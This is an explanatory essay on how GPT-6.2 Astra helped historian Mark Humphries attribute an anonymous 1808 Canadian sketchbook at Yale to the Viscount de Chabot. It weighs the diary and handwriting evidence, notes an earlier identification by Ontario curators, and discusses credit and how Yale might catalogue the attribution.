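# How historians and archivists responded when GPT-6.2 Astra identified the maker of an 1808 sketchbook at Yale

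## What is the sketchbook, and how did GPT-6.2 Astra name its maker?

In November 2026 the Canadian historian Mark Humphries reported that OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra had identified the maker of an anonymous 1808 sketchbook. The sketchbook, which records a journey through Canada in drawings and watercolours, belongs to the Beinecke Library, Yale's rare book and manuscript library (shelfmark WA MSS S-4271). The model took 22 minutes to name Louis-Guy-Charles-Guillaume de Rohan-Chabot (1780–1875), Viscount de Chabot, a French aristocrat who had served in the British Army. It also found a reference to a travel diary by Chabot, and Humphries then obtained copies and compared them with the sketchbook. In December he added that two public historians in Ontario (historians who work for museums and historic sites) had arrived at the same name about two years earlier but hadn't published it.

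Historians call this kind of judgement an attribution. It is a reasoned claim, held with more or less confidence, about who made an unsigned work. It can rest on handwriting, dates and places, style, or provenance (the record of who has owned an object and where it has been). The Yale sketchbook offers a fair amount of evidence about dates and places but very little of any other kind, which largely explains why it stayed anonymous and how GPT-6.2 Astra came to name its maker.

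### The book and the journey

This description comes mostly from *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery*, the post in which Humphries (2026) announced the result on his newsletter, *Generative History*. The sketchbook has a mottled leather cover and 84 pages, 34 of which carry pencil and ink drawings or watercolours. The artist labelled most of the pictures but dated only three. The only text is short captions, in an unusual hand with capital letters that stretch forward under the line and d's whose long tails curl back around the whole word. The captions contain only a few dozen words, too few to judge the writer's prose style, but the letters are distinctive enough for a reader to match them to a second sample, provided that one turns up and somebody knows whose papers to look in.

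The artist began the book in March 1808, and the first picture shows the shore of Newfoundland from a passing ship. The next pictures show the people and landscapes of Lower Canada (the British province that is now Quebec), along with a few churches, the fortifications at Chambly and Sir John Johnson's house southeast of Montreal. The artist then travelled west. A view dated 8 June shows Chaudière Falls, in what is now the city of Ottawa. A later drawing, captioned "Fort at St. Joseph's", shows a British post on an island at the northern end of Lake Huron. The artist went on as far as Fort William, on Lake Superior, and then returned to Montreal.

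This was the main route of the Canadian fur trade. Each spring the North West Company, a partnership of Montreal merchants, sent canoes loaded with trade goods up the Ottawa River and across the Great Lakes. At a summer meeting on Lake Superior, their crews exchanged the goods for furs that other crews had brought out of the interior. They used to meet at Grand Portage. According to the Manitoba Historical Society's *Henry’s Journal, Covering Adventures and Experiences in the Fur Trade*, the company abandoned that post in 1803 because it lay south of the Pigeon River, inside the United States, and moved to a new fort at the mouth of the Kaministiquia. The company named it Fort William after its chief partner, William McGillivray. In 1808 the fort was only a few years old, and anyone going there from Montreal more or less had to travel with the traders.

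The pictures matter regardless of who made them, because several of the places they show did not last. American troops burned Fort St. Joseph in 1814, during the War of 1812. In *The Implications of Fast History*, Humphries (2026) recalls visiting the site in 2019 and being struck by how few pictures from the fort's own time had survived. Archaeologists had uncovered buildings there whose purpose was still uncertain. When he later saw the drawing of the fort in the Yale sketchbook, he recognised its value at once because the artist had labelled many of the buildings. Knowing the artist's name could also help researchers find other papers by the same person that explain what the drawings show.

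The sketchbook's ownership history did not help identify its maker. Humphries wrote in his November post that Yale acquired the book through an antiquarian bookseller in 2020, and that private owners had apparently held it for decades before that. This history does not trace the owners back to 1808, so it gives researchers no family whose archives they could search. His December post says that Yale had owned the book for less than two years in December 2022, which points to a purchase in 2021, and that the seller was a private collector. A purchase in the last days of 2020 would just about fit both posts, and the bookseller may well have been acting for a collector. The exact date remains unsettled, but it does not affect the attribution.

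### Humphries and the test

Humphries is a professor of history at Wilfrid Laurier University in Waterloo, Ontario. He has worked on the fur trade since the pandemic, according to *历史学家用AI查明200年匿名素描本作者，称AI仍有局限、自己对它很矛盾* (2026), a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 of an interview he gave to Business Insider. Punto Informatico's *GPT 6.2 Astra risolve un mistero storico in 20 minuti* traces his interest in language models to a plan to digitise ten million pages of First World War documents, and to his discovery that the models could read handwriting. He was publishing tests of that skill before the sketchbook case. In *Has Google Quietly Solved Two of AI's Oldest Problems?*, he argued that old documents often turn into logic puzzles, in which a reader uses the letters they are sure of to work out the rest. He had long suspected that models would either master the problem as they grew or get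 stuck somewhat below the level of human experts.

In 2022, he was investigating who really wrote *Travels and Adventures in Canada and the Indian Territories*, a book credited to the fur trader Alexander Henry, when he found an entry for an anonymous sketchbook in the Beinecke's catalogue. The sketchbook was not yet online, so Yale sent him scans. Over the next few years he spent many hours trying to identify the artist, without success.

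The sketchbook gives a route and a few dates, and thousands of people travelled that route in the early nineteenth century. Humphries told Business Insider that the documents Astra went through mention hundreds of people, and that a researcher would have to check them one at a time. He thought a person could do it, but 凤凰网 reports that he doubted anyone would want to spend years on it. That seems a fair judgement for a little-known sketchbook. As he describes it, the obstacle was the time the search would take, since no step required an insight that historians lack.

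OpenAI gave Humphries access to GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, and he began testing it in late October 2026 in the ChatGPT desktop application for Windows. He first gave it other kinds of work, including checking an 8,002-row transcription of an account book from the merchant firm Shipboy & Henry against 353 images of the original pages. Astra used the book's arithmetic to find mistakes. If a quantity multiplied by a price did not give the written total, someone had misread a figure, and the neighbouring figures often showed which one. The work took a few hours, and GPT-6.2 Astra did it more thoroughly than two earlier models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.

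Humphries found the new model reliable but strange to read. It tended to answer in a friendly but roundabout, riddling style that looked wrong at first and then turned out to be technically correct. He also tried it on open questions about fur-trade sources, and Punto Informatico reports that it often replied with cautious hypotheses. These tests didn't show him where its limits were, so he gave it a problem he expected it to fail.

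He later explained that he made this choice because he wanted an obscure but bounded problem with no existing solution online. The problem was bounded because it had one right answer, a person who was on that journey in that year. If a solution had been online, a model that can search the web might have looked it up. As far as anyone has found, there was none, because the two Ontario historians had made their identification for an exhibition that visitors could see only in person and had put nothing about it online.

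Unlike an ordinary exam, this test had no answer key, because Humphries did not know who had made the sketchbook either. A confident wrong name would have looked much like a confident right one, at least until someone found evidence the model had not used.

### The search

Astra worked as an AI agent, meaning a language model that searches, opens sources and chooses its next steps without a person directing each one. Humphries describes the prompting as minimal. According to Geekweek Interia's *Tajemnica sprzed 200 lat rozwiązana w 22 minuty. AI zidentyfikowała autora szkicownika* (2026), he directed the model to the digitised sketchbook and asked it to find sources, and Astra then narrowed down a list of people who might have been the artist. It used only publicly available material. Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra identifies author of 1808 album in 22 minutes* (2026), the most detailed press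 account of the steps, gives the running time as 22 minutes and one second.

The search started from the pictures, treating their captions and dates as the log of a journey. The artist had sailed past Newfoundland, which rules out traders who had spent the winter inland or in Montreal. He then had time to look around the countryside near Montreal, was at Chaudière Falls on 8 June, and went on to the company's headquarters in the season of its annual meeting. A working canoeman is unlikely to have toured churches and country houses. The artist was more likely a visitor with leisure and good introductions, who would probably have left traces in his host's papers.

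The trace was in the diary of Joseph Frobisher, a veteran Montreal trader. According to the McGill Library's *Joseph Frobisher Collection*, he was a Yorkshireman who joined his brothers in the Canadian fur trade in 1769 and became a partner in the first North West Company in 1779. From 1787 he and Simon McTavish were the senior partners of the firm that controlled it. He retired in 1798 to his mansion, Beaver Hall, and served as secretary of the Beaver Club, the traders' dining society. McGill's archivists describe the diary, which he kept from 1806 to 1810, as "mostly a record of where he dined".

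Joseph Frobisher's diary is an unlikely place to look for an artist. SNAC's *Joseph Frobisher diary* gives its full title as "Diary of Memorandums and triffling Occurrences". The entries run from 1 January 1806 to 23 August 1810, less than three weeks before Frobisher's death, and fill 122 pages. Each page covers about two weeks on average, so most entries must be very short. But the diary lists his dinners and who attended them. A retired partner who still ate with the traders would have known who was in town and who had just left for the west, and he would have had reason to mention a titled Frenchman at the table.

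Frobisher's entry for 6 June 1808 mentions Chabot's departure for the interior with William McGillivray and William McKay. Radar Digital calls this the first clue. McKay was a North West Company trader, and McGillivray was the company's chief partner, after whom the fort was named. In early June McGillivray would have been on his way to the summer meeting, and Chabot, as his guest, would have been going there too. The dates also fit the sketchbook, though only just. On 8 June the artist was at Chaudière Falls, nearly 200 kilometres up the Ottawa River from Montreal. Two days would be quick against the current, but the partners travelled in light, fast canoes, and Frobisher may have been noting a departure that had already taken place.

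From that entry and what it could find about Chabot, the model concluded that he was probably the artist. He was in his late twenties in 1808 and spent part of that year in Canada. He was a French exile, but he had served in the British Army and lived among its officers, so he could easily have written the English caption on the drawing of Fort St. Joseph.

At this point the case for Chabot was good but entirely circumstantial. Frobisher's line places him on the right river in the right week, heading for the right place, but it does not show that he could draw or that he owned a sketchbook. McGillivray's party must have included other people, and the maker could have been one whom Frobisher did not name in his record of dinners. On this evidence, a careful historian would have written only "possibly Chabot" in a footnote.

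Humphries emphasizes the next step most. Once it had a name, Astra searched for Chabot and found a reference to a diary of his travels in a footnote of a 2014 doctoral thesis. Radar Digital identifies the thesis's author as the historian Juliette Reboul. Punto Informatico says the thesis was about refugees from the French Revolution and that the footnote pointed to diaries in two archives that historians had ignored. Geekweek Interia places the footnote in Humphries's own dissertation, but this must be a mistake, since the other two accounts are consistent with each other and a thesis on French exiles is where one would expect a reference to Chabot's papers.

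Someone working on the sketchbook would also have had little reason to look there. The sketchbook belongs to the history of the fur trade, and people who study the fur trade read about canoes, companies and the Great Lakes. Reboul was writing about exiles. Only Chabot's name connects the two subjects, and a researcher who does not have the name yet cannot search for it. This may be why years of work on the drawings had not identified the maker, while the path from Frobisher's diary to the footnote was short. With hundreds of candidates, this kind of search has to be repeated for each plausible one, which is dull work for a person but quick for an agent.

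Astra could not access the diary, which survives on microfilm in the Lafayette Collection, with copies at Cleveland State University in Ohio. It had read only a footnote about the diary, but it predicted that examining the diary would prove the hypothesis and recommended that Humphries get a copy.

That prediction could have failed in several ways. The diary's handwriting might have looked nothing like the captions. Chabot might have turned back at the Sault, reached Lake Huron in the wrong month, or written a long, chatty journal that never mentioned drawing. Any of these would have weakened the attribution, and a mismatch in the handwriting would probably have ruled it out. By pointing to the diary, Astra gave Humphries a way to check the attribution, which he had lacked. A second argument from the sources it had already used could not have helped him as much.

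### What was left for Humphries

After 22 minutes, Humphries had a name, a circumstantial argument for it and the location of an unread manuscript. He did the rest of the work himself, writing to the archives for reproductions, reading the diary, and comparing its handwriting, dates and places with those of the sketchbook. An entry in which Chabot describes making one of the drawings convinced him. Punto Informatico reports that he then needed about three full days to write up the discovery the way he wanted.

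Humphries started testing the model in late October and published on 24 November, so the request to the archives, the comparison and the writing still took only about a month altogether. The 22 minutes cover only the part that a computer could do with sources already online. In the subtitle of his post, Humphries credits the model with researching historical problems "from end to end", which is a little generous here. Astra planned the decisive check but could not carry it out, because the evidence was on a reel of film that somebody had to request.

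The Chabot diary was a second, unexpected result. It runs to about 162 manuscript pages and describes life in Canada in detail. Associated documents include letters and commercial records relevant to the North West Company. Humphries expects the diary to interest historians of Canada and the fur trade even without the drawings.

He also gave the problem to a competing model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In about 35 minutes, it too named Chabot as the probable artist, but Radar Digital reports that it did not find the diary.

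The agreement between the two models is weaker support for Chabot than it looks. Both could draw on much the same public record, and if a line in Frobisher's diary was misleading, it could have misled them both. The rerun does suggest that more than one company's system could find the name by late 2026, so Astra's success at that stage was probably not a fluke. But only Astra found the diary that offered a way to test the name. If Humphries had run only Fable, he would have had a plausible viscount and no obvious way to check the identification unless he looked for Chabot's papers himself. A single run of each model can't show whether Astra is reliably better at finding that kind of footnote or was lucky in its search terms that day.

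## How strong is the evidence for Chabot, and who identified him first?

Everything Humphries found in the diary pointed to Chabot as the artist. But the handwriting, the route and the mention of drawing differ considerably in strength as evidence, and anyone arguing for another artist needs a different explanation for each.

### What the diary adds

Geekweek Interia reports that Humphries thought the handwriting in the two books looked identical, though he says he is no handwriting expert. If he is right, one person wrote both the diary and the captions. That would rule out nearly everyone who travelled with Chabot, because people in the same canoe would have followed the same route and seen the same views on the same dates, but would be unlikely to have the same unusual handwriting. It would not prove who made the pictures, because people sometimes caption other people's drawings.

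The comparison was also uneven, because the captions contain only a few dozen words while the diary fills about 162 pages. Everyone's handwriting varies, so a reader who searches 162 pages for a d with a long curling tail will probably find one eventually. The strength of the match depends on how regularly Chabot wrote his d's that way and how rarely other people did. A d that curls back to the left was fairly common around 1800, because many writers had learned it from their teachers. A tail that reaches back over the whole word was presumably much rarer, and so were capitals that stretch forward under the line. Finding both habits in both books is probably strong evidence, but "looks identical" doesn't measure how strong.

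The diary also let Humphries follow Chabot beyond Montreal, where the account in Frobisher's note ends. According to Geekweek Interia, he found that the diary's dates and places matched the sketchbook's. The artist dated the view of Chaudière Falls 8 June, and Radar Digital reports that Chabot recorded his arrival at Fort St. Joseph on 18 June. The canoe route between them is roughly 750 kilometres, so a single party would have had to average about 75 kilometres a day. That pace would have been hard for a heavily loaded freight canoe to sustain, but it is believable for the light canoes in which the company's partners travelled.

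This agreement rules out people who made the journey in another year and the soldiers stationed at Fort St. Joseph, who could have drawn the fort but had no reason to be at Chaudière Falls in early June. It can't rule out anyone else in Chabot's party. Some of it also isn't new evidence. GPT-6.2 Astra picked Chabot because Frobisher's note fitted the route, so the diary was always likely to agree with the sketchbook about the first days out of Montreal. The agreement on Lake Huron is stronger evidence, since Chabot might have turned back or taken three weeks to get there.

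Humphries relies on the entry of 18 June 1808 to show that Chabot could draw, since neither the handwriting nor the route shows this. Radar Digital quotes Chabot's words, "I made a sketch", and reports that he described the same view of the fort that appears on one page of the sketchbook. *OpenAI’s latest model cracked a historical mystery*, a TechCrunch interview with Humphries reposted by the Jordanian news site Ammon News, describes the entry as a detailed account of sketching one of the images.

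The entry rules out the possibility that Chabot merely owned the book or wrote in it, at least for that one drawing. How much more it rules out depends on which details match. If Fort St. Joseph had one obvious place to draw from, such as the landing, most visitors who drew would have sat there, and a matching viewpoint would mean fairly little. A matching arrangement of buildings would be much stronger evidence. The labels on the drawing might also help. Someone who had just arrived by canoe could hardly have known what each building was for, so the artist must have had help from the garrison. If Chabot also wrote about being shown round, or used the same names for the buildings, it would be hard to attribute the drawing and the entry to different people.

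### Could someone else have made it?

Chabot's two named companions, McGillivray and McKay, were on the same river as the artist in the same week, but they were established traders and the artist was apparently a newcomer. A stronger candidate than either would be someone no source names, perhaps a friend or servant who crossed the Atlantic with Chabot and stayed with him as far as Lake Superior. That person would fit the dates and places as well as Chabot does.

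This companion could be the artist, though, only if he wrote just like Chabot or let Chabot write the captions. He would also have had to draw the fort from the same place where Chabot was making his own sketch. That isn't absurd, since friends do sketch together. But Frobisher's note, as Radar Digital reports it, mentions no second visitor. Frobisher might have overlooked a servant more easily than a gentleman.

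The Yale book could also be a later copy. A traveller might come home with loose sketches and redraw them neatly in a bound volume, or a relative might do it for him decades afterwards. The entry of 18 June doesn't rule this out, because Chabot would have written it whether the Yale page is his original sketch or a copy. The handwriting counts against a relative, who would normally have written the captions in his or her own hand. If Chabot made the copy himself, he would still be the maker, but historians would have to treat the pictures with more care because he would have been relying partly on memory.

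The sketchbook's appearance suggests, but does not prove, that it is an original rather than a copy. Fifty of its 84 pages have no drawing, and the artist moved between pencil, ink and watercolour, whereas someone making a fair copy tends to fill the pages evenly and finish them to the same standard. A watermark could provide stronger evidence, because British papermakers of the period often included the year. A date after 1808 would prove that the book was a copy, but an earlier date would not rule that out, since people used old paper.

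Even if Chabot wrote the captions, he could have been labelling pictures he had collected from other people. Albums with drawings by several friends were common among people of his class. The diary entry is evidence that he drew the view of the fort himself, but the book has 33 other illustrated pages. Attributing those to him requires arguing that the same person drew all of them, and the handwriting and itinerary are not evidence either way. An art historian could judge this fairly quickly from the scans by comparing how trees, water and figures are drawn on different pages.

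The other explanations of the evidence are all rather contrived. The best of them requires an unrecorded companion who drew the whole journey, handed his book to Chabot for captions, and happened to draw Fort St. Joseph from the spot that Chabot chose on the same day. It is much simpler to suppose that Chabot was the sole artist. It also seems more likely that Chabot made most of the drawings and someone else added a few than that Chabot made none.

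### An illustrative calculation

Some arithmetic with invented numbers helps show how the evidence adds up, and where adding it up goes wrong. Suppose 500 people could have made the sketchbook, so Chabot has 499 rivals.

| Test | Assumed share of rivals who pass | Rivals left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | | 499 |
| Dates and places fit | 1 in 50 | about 10 |
| Handwriting fits too | 1 in 20 | about 0.5 |
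| Sketch entry fits too | 1 in 100 | about 0.005 |

Five thousandths of a person is an average. If historians faced 200 mysteries just like this one, they would expect about one rival in total to pass all the tests by luck. If each of the 500 people was equally likely to be the artist at the start, the odds are now 1 to 0.005 in Chabot's favour, a probability of about 99.5 per cent. No single test is very severe. One person in 20 would pass the handwriting test, for example. The combined evidence is strong because the chances of passing each test by luck are multiplied together.

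But multiplying is only right if passing one test makes a rival no more likely to pass the next, which is plainly false here. The ten or so rivals who fit the dates and places are mostly the people in the same canoes as Chabot, so if he reached Fort St. Joseph on 18 June, they did too. The figure of 1 in 100 for the sketch entry may be fair for a random traveller, who was probably nowhere near the fort that day. But the calculation has already excluded the travellers who were elsewhere, so using that figure counts the same fact twice.

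For people who were at the fort with Chabot, a more reasonable figure might be 1 in 5. That leaves 10 × 1/20 × 1/5 = 0.1 rivals and lowers the probability that it was Chabot to about 91 per cent. If the handwriting test is weaker than assumed and 1 companion in 5 would have passed it, 0.4 rivals remain and the probability falls to about 71 per cent. Changing these two rather uncertain guesses reduces near certainty to what a careful historian would call "probably".

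The handwriting and the route may also not be independent evidence. If the d's and capitals partly reflect a French schooling, they would distinguish Chabot very well from Scottish fur traders but poorly from another French exile, the kind of friend he might have brought along. Humphries also judged all the tests himself, with Chabot's name already in mind, and someone who has just found a promising date tends to be more lenient about a doubtful handwriting match. In his favour, he had given the model this problem because he expected it to fail, so he can't have been very attached to the answer.

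The lower figures probably understate the case for Chabot, because they treat all ten companions as possible artists. Most canoemen could not write, let alone caption watercolours in English. With three plausible companions instead of ten, and the original 1 in 20 for handwriting, 0.03 rivals remain and Chabot's probability returns to about 97 per cent. The calculation also accounts for the common worry that a search through hundreds of names can turn up a good match by chance, because it starts with 499 rivals. Astra settled on one name before pointing Humphries to that man's papers, so he did not try a hundred diaries until one fitted.

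Radar Digital reports that the handwriting, itinerary and description of the view together settled the question for Humphries. That conclusion is slightly stronger than the evidence allows until other people have examined it. Nearly all the doubt is about whether one of the few people who travelled with Chabot made the sketchbook instead. More evidence about the route won't resolve this, so historians need evidence that distinguishes Chabot from his companions.

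### What would strengthen the case

A published side-by-side comparison of the handwriting by a trained examiner would help most. Anyone can browse the sketchbook on Yale's website, but the diary is on microfilm, and few readers will order a reel to check a detail such as the letter d. A good comparison would cover every letter in the captions, show how Chabot usually wrote it, and include samples from other people of the time, preferably including a few French exiles. Ideally, the examiner would not know which samples were Chabot's. This would be easy to arrange, and it could give sceptics stronger evidence to answer than the claim that the handwriting "looks identical".

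A full transcription of the diary would be nearly as useful. The entry of 18 June concerns one drawing, and Chabot may have mentioned others. If he noted that he drew Chaudière Falls on 8 June, or a church near Montreal in April, each mention would link another page to him. The entries could also count against him, for example if he described in detail a sketch that is missing from the Yale book, or wrote that he had lost his drawing things in a rapid a week before one of the later pictures. A student could compare the 34 illustrated pages with the diary's roughly 162 pages in a few weeks.

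The transcription would also show whether anyone else in the party drew, which matters most for the remaining rivals. And it would confirm that the diary is Chabot's. The sketchbook's attribution can't be more secure than the diary's, and the film belongs to a collection that bears another family's name. Frobisher's note provides an independent check, since a diary whose writer leaves Montreal with McGillivray and McKay in that same week is almost certainly Chabot's.

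Further provenance could provide evidence that does not depend on judgments about handwriting. The bookseller or the last collector may know where the sketchbook's earlier owners got it. Tracing it to a house where Chabot or his descendants lived, or to a sale of their belongings, would support the attribution to Chabot. A signed drawing by Chabot from another journey would also help, by allowing its style to be compared with that of the sketchbook's pictures.

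### The identification in Ontario

Two people had already reached the same conclusion, and Humphries had unknowingly prompted their research. In *The Implications of Fast History*, Humphries explains that in December 2022 he wrote to Parks Canada, the federal agency that runs Fort St. Joseph as a historic site. He thought the staff would want to see the labelled drawing of their fort, which they were unlikely to find on their own.

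After some discussion, he sent a copy of the image and the Yale reference to Parks Canada's field historian for Ontario in January 2023. They exchanged a few more messages that winter. After that he heard nothing and assumed the matter had ended. When he took his family back to the fort in the summer of 2026, he did not see the drawing on display and concluded that it must not have been very important.

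A historian at Fort St. Joseph had forwarded the image in the winter of 2023, and it reached Fort William Historical Park in Thunder Bay. The park is a reconstruction of the fort where the artist turned back for Montreal. Its staff need to know what the fort and its visitors looked like in the early 1800s, so a dated book of drawings by someone who had been there interested them. It also helps that historians who work on a fur-trade post regularly read the letters and journals of the people who passed through it.

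Abe Zettek, the park's curator, set out to discover who had made the drawings. He and a colleague, Shawn Patterson, identified Chabot while preparing an exhibit. Humphries places this two years before his own post, or around the end of 2024. Zettek later found the Chabot diary. But there was no online record of the exhibit, and the two had published nothing by 24 November 2026, when Humphries announced his result. Zettek read the post and contacted Humphries.

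On these dates, Zettek and Patterson took somewhat under two years to get from the image to the name. They had a museum to run and presumably left the question alone for weeks at a time, so that figure overstates the work involved. In his November post, Humphries wrote that "it would be unlikely that a human could replicate what it did", but Zettek and Patterson had already made the identification, though more slowly. Humphries had softened the claim by the next day, in the Business Insider interview that 凤凰网 summarised.

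Ammon News quotes him as saying of the diary that fur-trade and Canadian historians "would never read" Reboul's thesis, and that nobody in his field would ever come across such a thing. The Ontario story also undercuts this claim, because the curator of a fur-trade site found the diary, by whatever route, after he had Chabot's name. The claim was still a reasonable guess about historians who have no reason to look up Chabot.

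### Does it count as independent confirmation?

Zettek and Patterson's identification supports Astra's in one important sense. Astra could not have copied their answer, and they reached it long before the model existed. People who knew the fur trade well had looked at the same puzzle and picked the same man out of hundreds, so Astra did not invent a connection that no competent person would have made. This is better support than the second model's agreement, because the Ontario pair brought knowledge and habits of their own and Zettek, unlike Fable 5.2, went on to find the diary.

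But two investigations can be independent and still rest on the same evidence. Humphries describes the research in Ontario as remarkably similar to Astra's, and both started from the same drawings and ended at the same diary. If Chabot had captioned a friend's pictures, the Ontario historians and Humphries could all have been misled in the same way. In the illustrative calculation, a second investigation makes it less likely that someone misread a date or was too generous about the handwriting, but it doesn't reduce the number of people who were at Fort St. Joseph with Chabot on 18 June.

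How much Zettek and Patterson's identification of Chabot strengthens the case depends on details that they are best placed to supply. They may have relied on Frobisher's note alone, or on another letter or journal that Astra never opened. A different source would be new evidence, and probably the most valuable result of the coincidence. It also matters whether Zettek compared the handwriting himself and whether he had doubts about any of the drawings.

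Humphries's account relies on what Zettek told him, and Zettek had read the November post before he wrote. There is no good reason to doubt either man. Humphries gave up a claim to have been first when he published the account, and people rarely invent stories that work against them. He did benefit in one way, because he uses the Ontario research to argue that the problem he gave Astra was one that working historians really take on. A dated exhibit label or planning document with Chabot's name on it would settle the timing.

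### Who deserves the credit?

Zettek and Patterson were the first people known to have identified Chabot as the artist. Humphries was the first to publish the name with evidence that others could check. Scholars usually give priority to whoever publishes first, a practical custom because researchers elsewhere can't use or correct a finding that stays in an office or a gallery. By that custom, Humphries gets credit for the attribution. He broke no convention by announcing it, since he had no way of knowing about the exhibit.

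The rule suits university historians better than it suits museum staff, however. Professors publish articles, whereas curators often produce an exhibit, and their institution may never ask for anything else. Anyone who went to Thunder Bay could see the exhibit there, even if it didn't appear in online searches. It would be harsh to disregard two years of successful research because it was presented in an exhibit rather than online. Humphries evidently agrees, because he wrote his December post partly to "make sure that Abe and Shawn get credit", and he published it less than two weeks after the first one.

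He deserves credit for more than publishing first. Without his letter to Parks Canada, Zettek and Patterson might not have heard of the book until Yale digitised it. He also did the checking that turned Astra's suggestion into an attribution. Ammon News reports that he considers the find significant but probably not one that would make a historian's career. That seems about right, and it may be why everyone involved has been civil.

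The diary was already known before 2026. Archivists had preserved and filmed it, and Reboul had cited it for a purpose that, as Humphries told TechCrunch, had nothing to do with the fur trade. Zettek and Astra each found that it mattered to the sketchbook, which Reboul had probably never heard of. Reboul should get a citation for the diary, and Zettek and Astra should get one for connecting it to the sketchbook.

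Astra's contribution is harder to credit in the usual ways. It found the name and the footnote with very little guidance, and a research assistant who did as much would expect a warm acknowledgement and perhaps a place on the title page. But scholarly credit comes with responsibility, and if someone shows that the handwriting doesn't match, Humphries will have to answer for the attribution and decide whether to withdraw it. He sensibly described exactly what the model did and put his own name to the conclusion.

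Zettek and Patterson identified Chabot in about 2024. Humphries reached the same name independently in 2026, using GPT-6.2 Astra, and was the first to publish it. Reboul had cited the diary in 2014. A fair note on the sketchbook would therefore include all three contributions. Zettek and Patterson can no longer be the first to announce the name, but they can still publish how they arrived at it. They have had longer than anyone else to think about the drawings, and they work where the artist's outward journey ended.

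## How did Yale, archivists and art historians respond?

According to 凤凰网, Humphries told Business Insider that a Yale librarian he had contacted welcomed the finding, but that the university had not yet acted on it. Yale did not answer Business Insider's request for comment. On 26 November, Radar Digital noted that the identification was an attribution based on Humphries's research, not a formal update to Yale's catalogue.

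None of this suggests that Yale doubts him. Humphries published his post on a Tuesday and spoke to Business Insider the next day, the day before Thanksgiving. Unless the reporter knew about the post in advance, Yale had about a day to reply, in a week when many American university offices close early. The librarian's welcome doesn't show that Yale agrees with him. It reached the public only through Humphries, and a librarian can welcome interest in an obscure item without having compared any handwriting.

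No art historian appears to have commented publicly on the attribution by early December, and neither do Juliette Reboul or Cleveland State University.

Yale's formal decision is whether to change the catalogue record, the library's official description of the sketchbook, including its maker. Most people who come across the book in future will start from that record, and many will never read Humphries's post.

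### How a library names a maker

Cataloguers prefer to copy a maker's name from the object itself. The William L. Clements Library's *Sketches from nature made in Upper Canada*, a catalogue record at the University of Michigan, describes a set of Canadian views from the same decade as the Yale book. Their handwritten title page credits them to "E. Walsh, M.D., 49th Regt.", so the library lists Edward Walsh (1756–1832) as the creator without qualification. The cataloguer was less sure of the date and entered it as "20 August [1804?]". By convention, square brackets mark information the cataloguer has supplied, and a question mark shows doubt.

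The Yale sketchbook has only short captions, so a cataloguer would have to find the artist's name elsewhere, possibly in the object's history. The McCord Museum's *Niagara* describes a sketchbook from 1792–1794 by Lady Simcoe, whose husband governed Upper Canada at the time. The only inscription the museum lists is the word "Niagara" on the cover, yet it states that she made the sketches. It also explains how it got her papers, which came from a family in Devon. A collector named Stewart bought them from a London antiques dealer in 1981 or 1982. A record can name the artist firmly and still mark other details as doubtful, as this one does by giving the sketchbook's place of origin as "Canada ?".

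The Yale sketchbook has no known history of that kind, so the case for Chabot rests on his diary. A cataloguer can use that sort of evidence, but it isn't in the sketchbook itself, so the record has to include a reference that lets readers find it.

The Yale Center for British Art's record for *Sketches in the Canadas*, a portfolio of hand-coloured lithographs published in London in 1840, is a good example of citing evidence for an attribution. The museum lists Coke Smyth as the creator and Charles Bentley as a contributor. Its note quotes a German dictionary of artists that credits the work to both men, and gives the volume, year and page. A reader who wonders why Bentley is listed can look up page 531 and judge the attribution.

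The same record also shows a more routine part of the job, choosing one form of a name. The German dictionary has "Coke Smith", but the museum files the work under "Smyth". Libraries use one form so that a single search finds everything by the same person. The choice would matter for Chabot, whose surname was Rohan-Chabot and whom the press has called both "Vicomte de Chabot" and "Viscount of Chabot". If Yale filed the sketchbook under one form and Cleveland State filed the diary under another, a researcher who found one could easily miss the other.

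When cataloguers think a name is probable but not certain, they can put "attributed to" in front of it or add a question mark. American research libraries also have a standard role, "attributed name", which cataloguers can give a person instead of "artist". A more cautious cataloguer can leave the maker as unknown and mention the candidate only in a note. A name in the creator field usually appears in a list of search results, but a note appears only when someone opens the full record.

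A change of this kind often begins with a message from an outsider. The McCord Museum's record for *Sketches in the Canadas*, a 1968 portfolio with Smyth's title, includes a notice that the museum updates its information to reflect new research, and gives an email address for anyone who knows more. Procedures vary after that, but a curator would normally want to see the evidence and decide how firmly to state the new name. The cataloguer should then change the name and add a note at the same time, so that later readers know where the name came from.

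### What Yale could write

Yale could reasonably add Chabot's name now if it calls him the attributed artist. A note might read: "Attributed to the Viscount de Chabot on the basis of handwriting and his diary entry of 18 June 1808, which describes sketching Fort St. Joseph (see fol. 17r)." Humphries places the drawing of the fort on fol. 17r, the front of the seventeenth leaf. The note would then cite his post and the earlier identification by Zettek and Patterson.

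Yale has a reason to wait, because Humphries is so far the only person to have published a comparison of the two books, and he isn't a handwriting expert. If he is wrong, Yale would have helped to spread the mistake. But if the book stays entirely anonymous, researchers working on Chabot or on French exiles will have no reason to open a record for an unnamed traveller in Canada, and one of them might know of a letter that settles the question. The word "attributed" indicates the doubt while still letting readers find the book.

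The diary entry covers only one drawing, so naming Chabot as the artist without qualification would go too far for now. Yale could list him as the attributed artist of the whole book and say in the note that the fort page is the best documented. Cataloguers don't usually include that much detail for a small manuscript, but here it would take only one sentence.

A newer reason to give the source is that AI agents read library catalogues and would probably treat a Yale record as good evidence. Suppose Yale lists Chabot because of Humphries's post and doesn't say so. A historian who later asks a model to check the attribution might get the answer that Yale University independently names the same man, when the record only repeats Humphries's conclusion. This happened with printed reference books long before AI, but a model can repeat the error to many people in an afternoon. A note citing the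 post would let a careful reader or model see that there is still only one published argument.

The citation is a small problem because Humphries published in an online newsletter, which he can edit or take down whenever he likes. By contrast, anyone can still check the page in the 1911 German dictionary that the Yale Center for British Art cites. Yale could save a copy of the newsletter, or Humphries could write up the case for a journal with images of the diary. A journal article would be much better, since the note could then refer readers to the handwriting as well as to his opinion of it.

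The note would not need to mention GPT-6.2 Astra. If the handwriting and the diary entry are good evidence, it doesn't matter how Humphries came to look at them, and a reader curious about the search can follow the citation. If a name had come from a model and nobody had checked it, the model's output would be the only basis for the attribution, and the library would have to tell readers so or, preferably, leave the name out.

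Yale is also better placed than anyone else to test the claim, because it owns the sketchbook. Its conservators could check whether the captions and the pen drawings are in the same ink. If they are, it would be a little harder to argue that Chabot labelled someone else's pictures. The library's purchase file should identify the bookseller and may record what the seller knew about earlier owners. Neither check requires the diary or a historian of the fur trade, and the file might take less than an hour to read.

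### What was online and what was not

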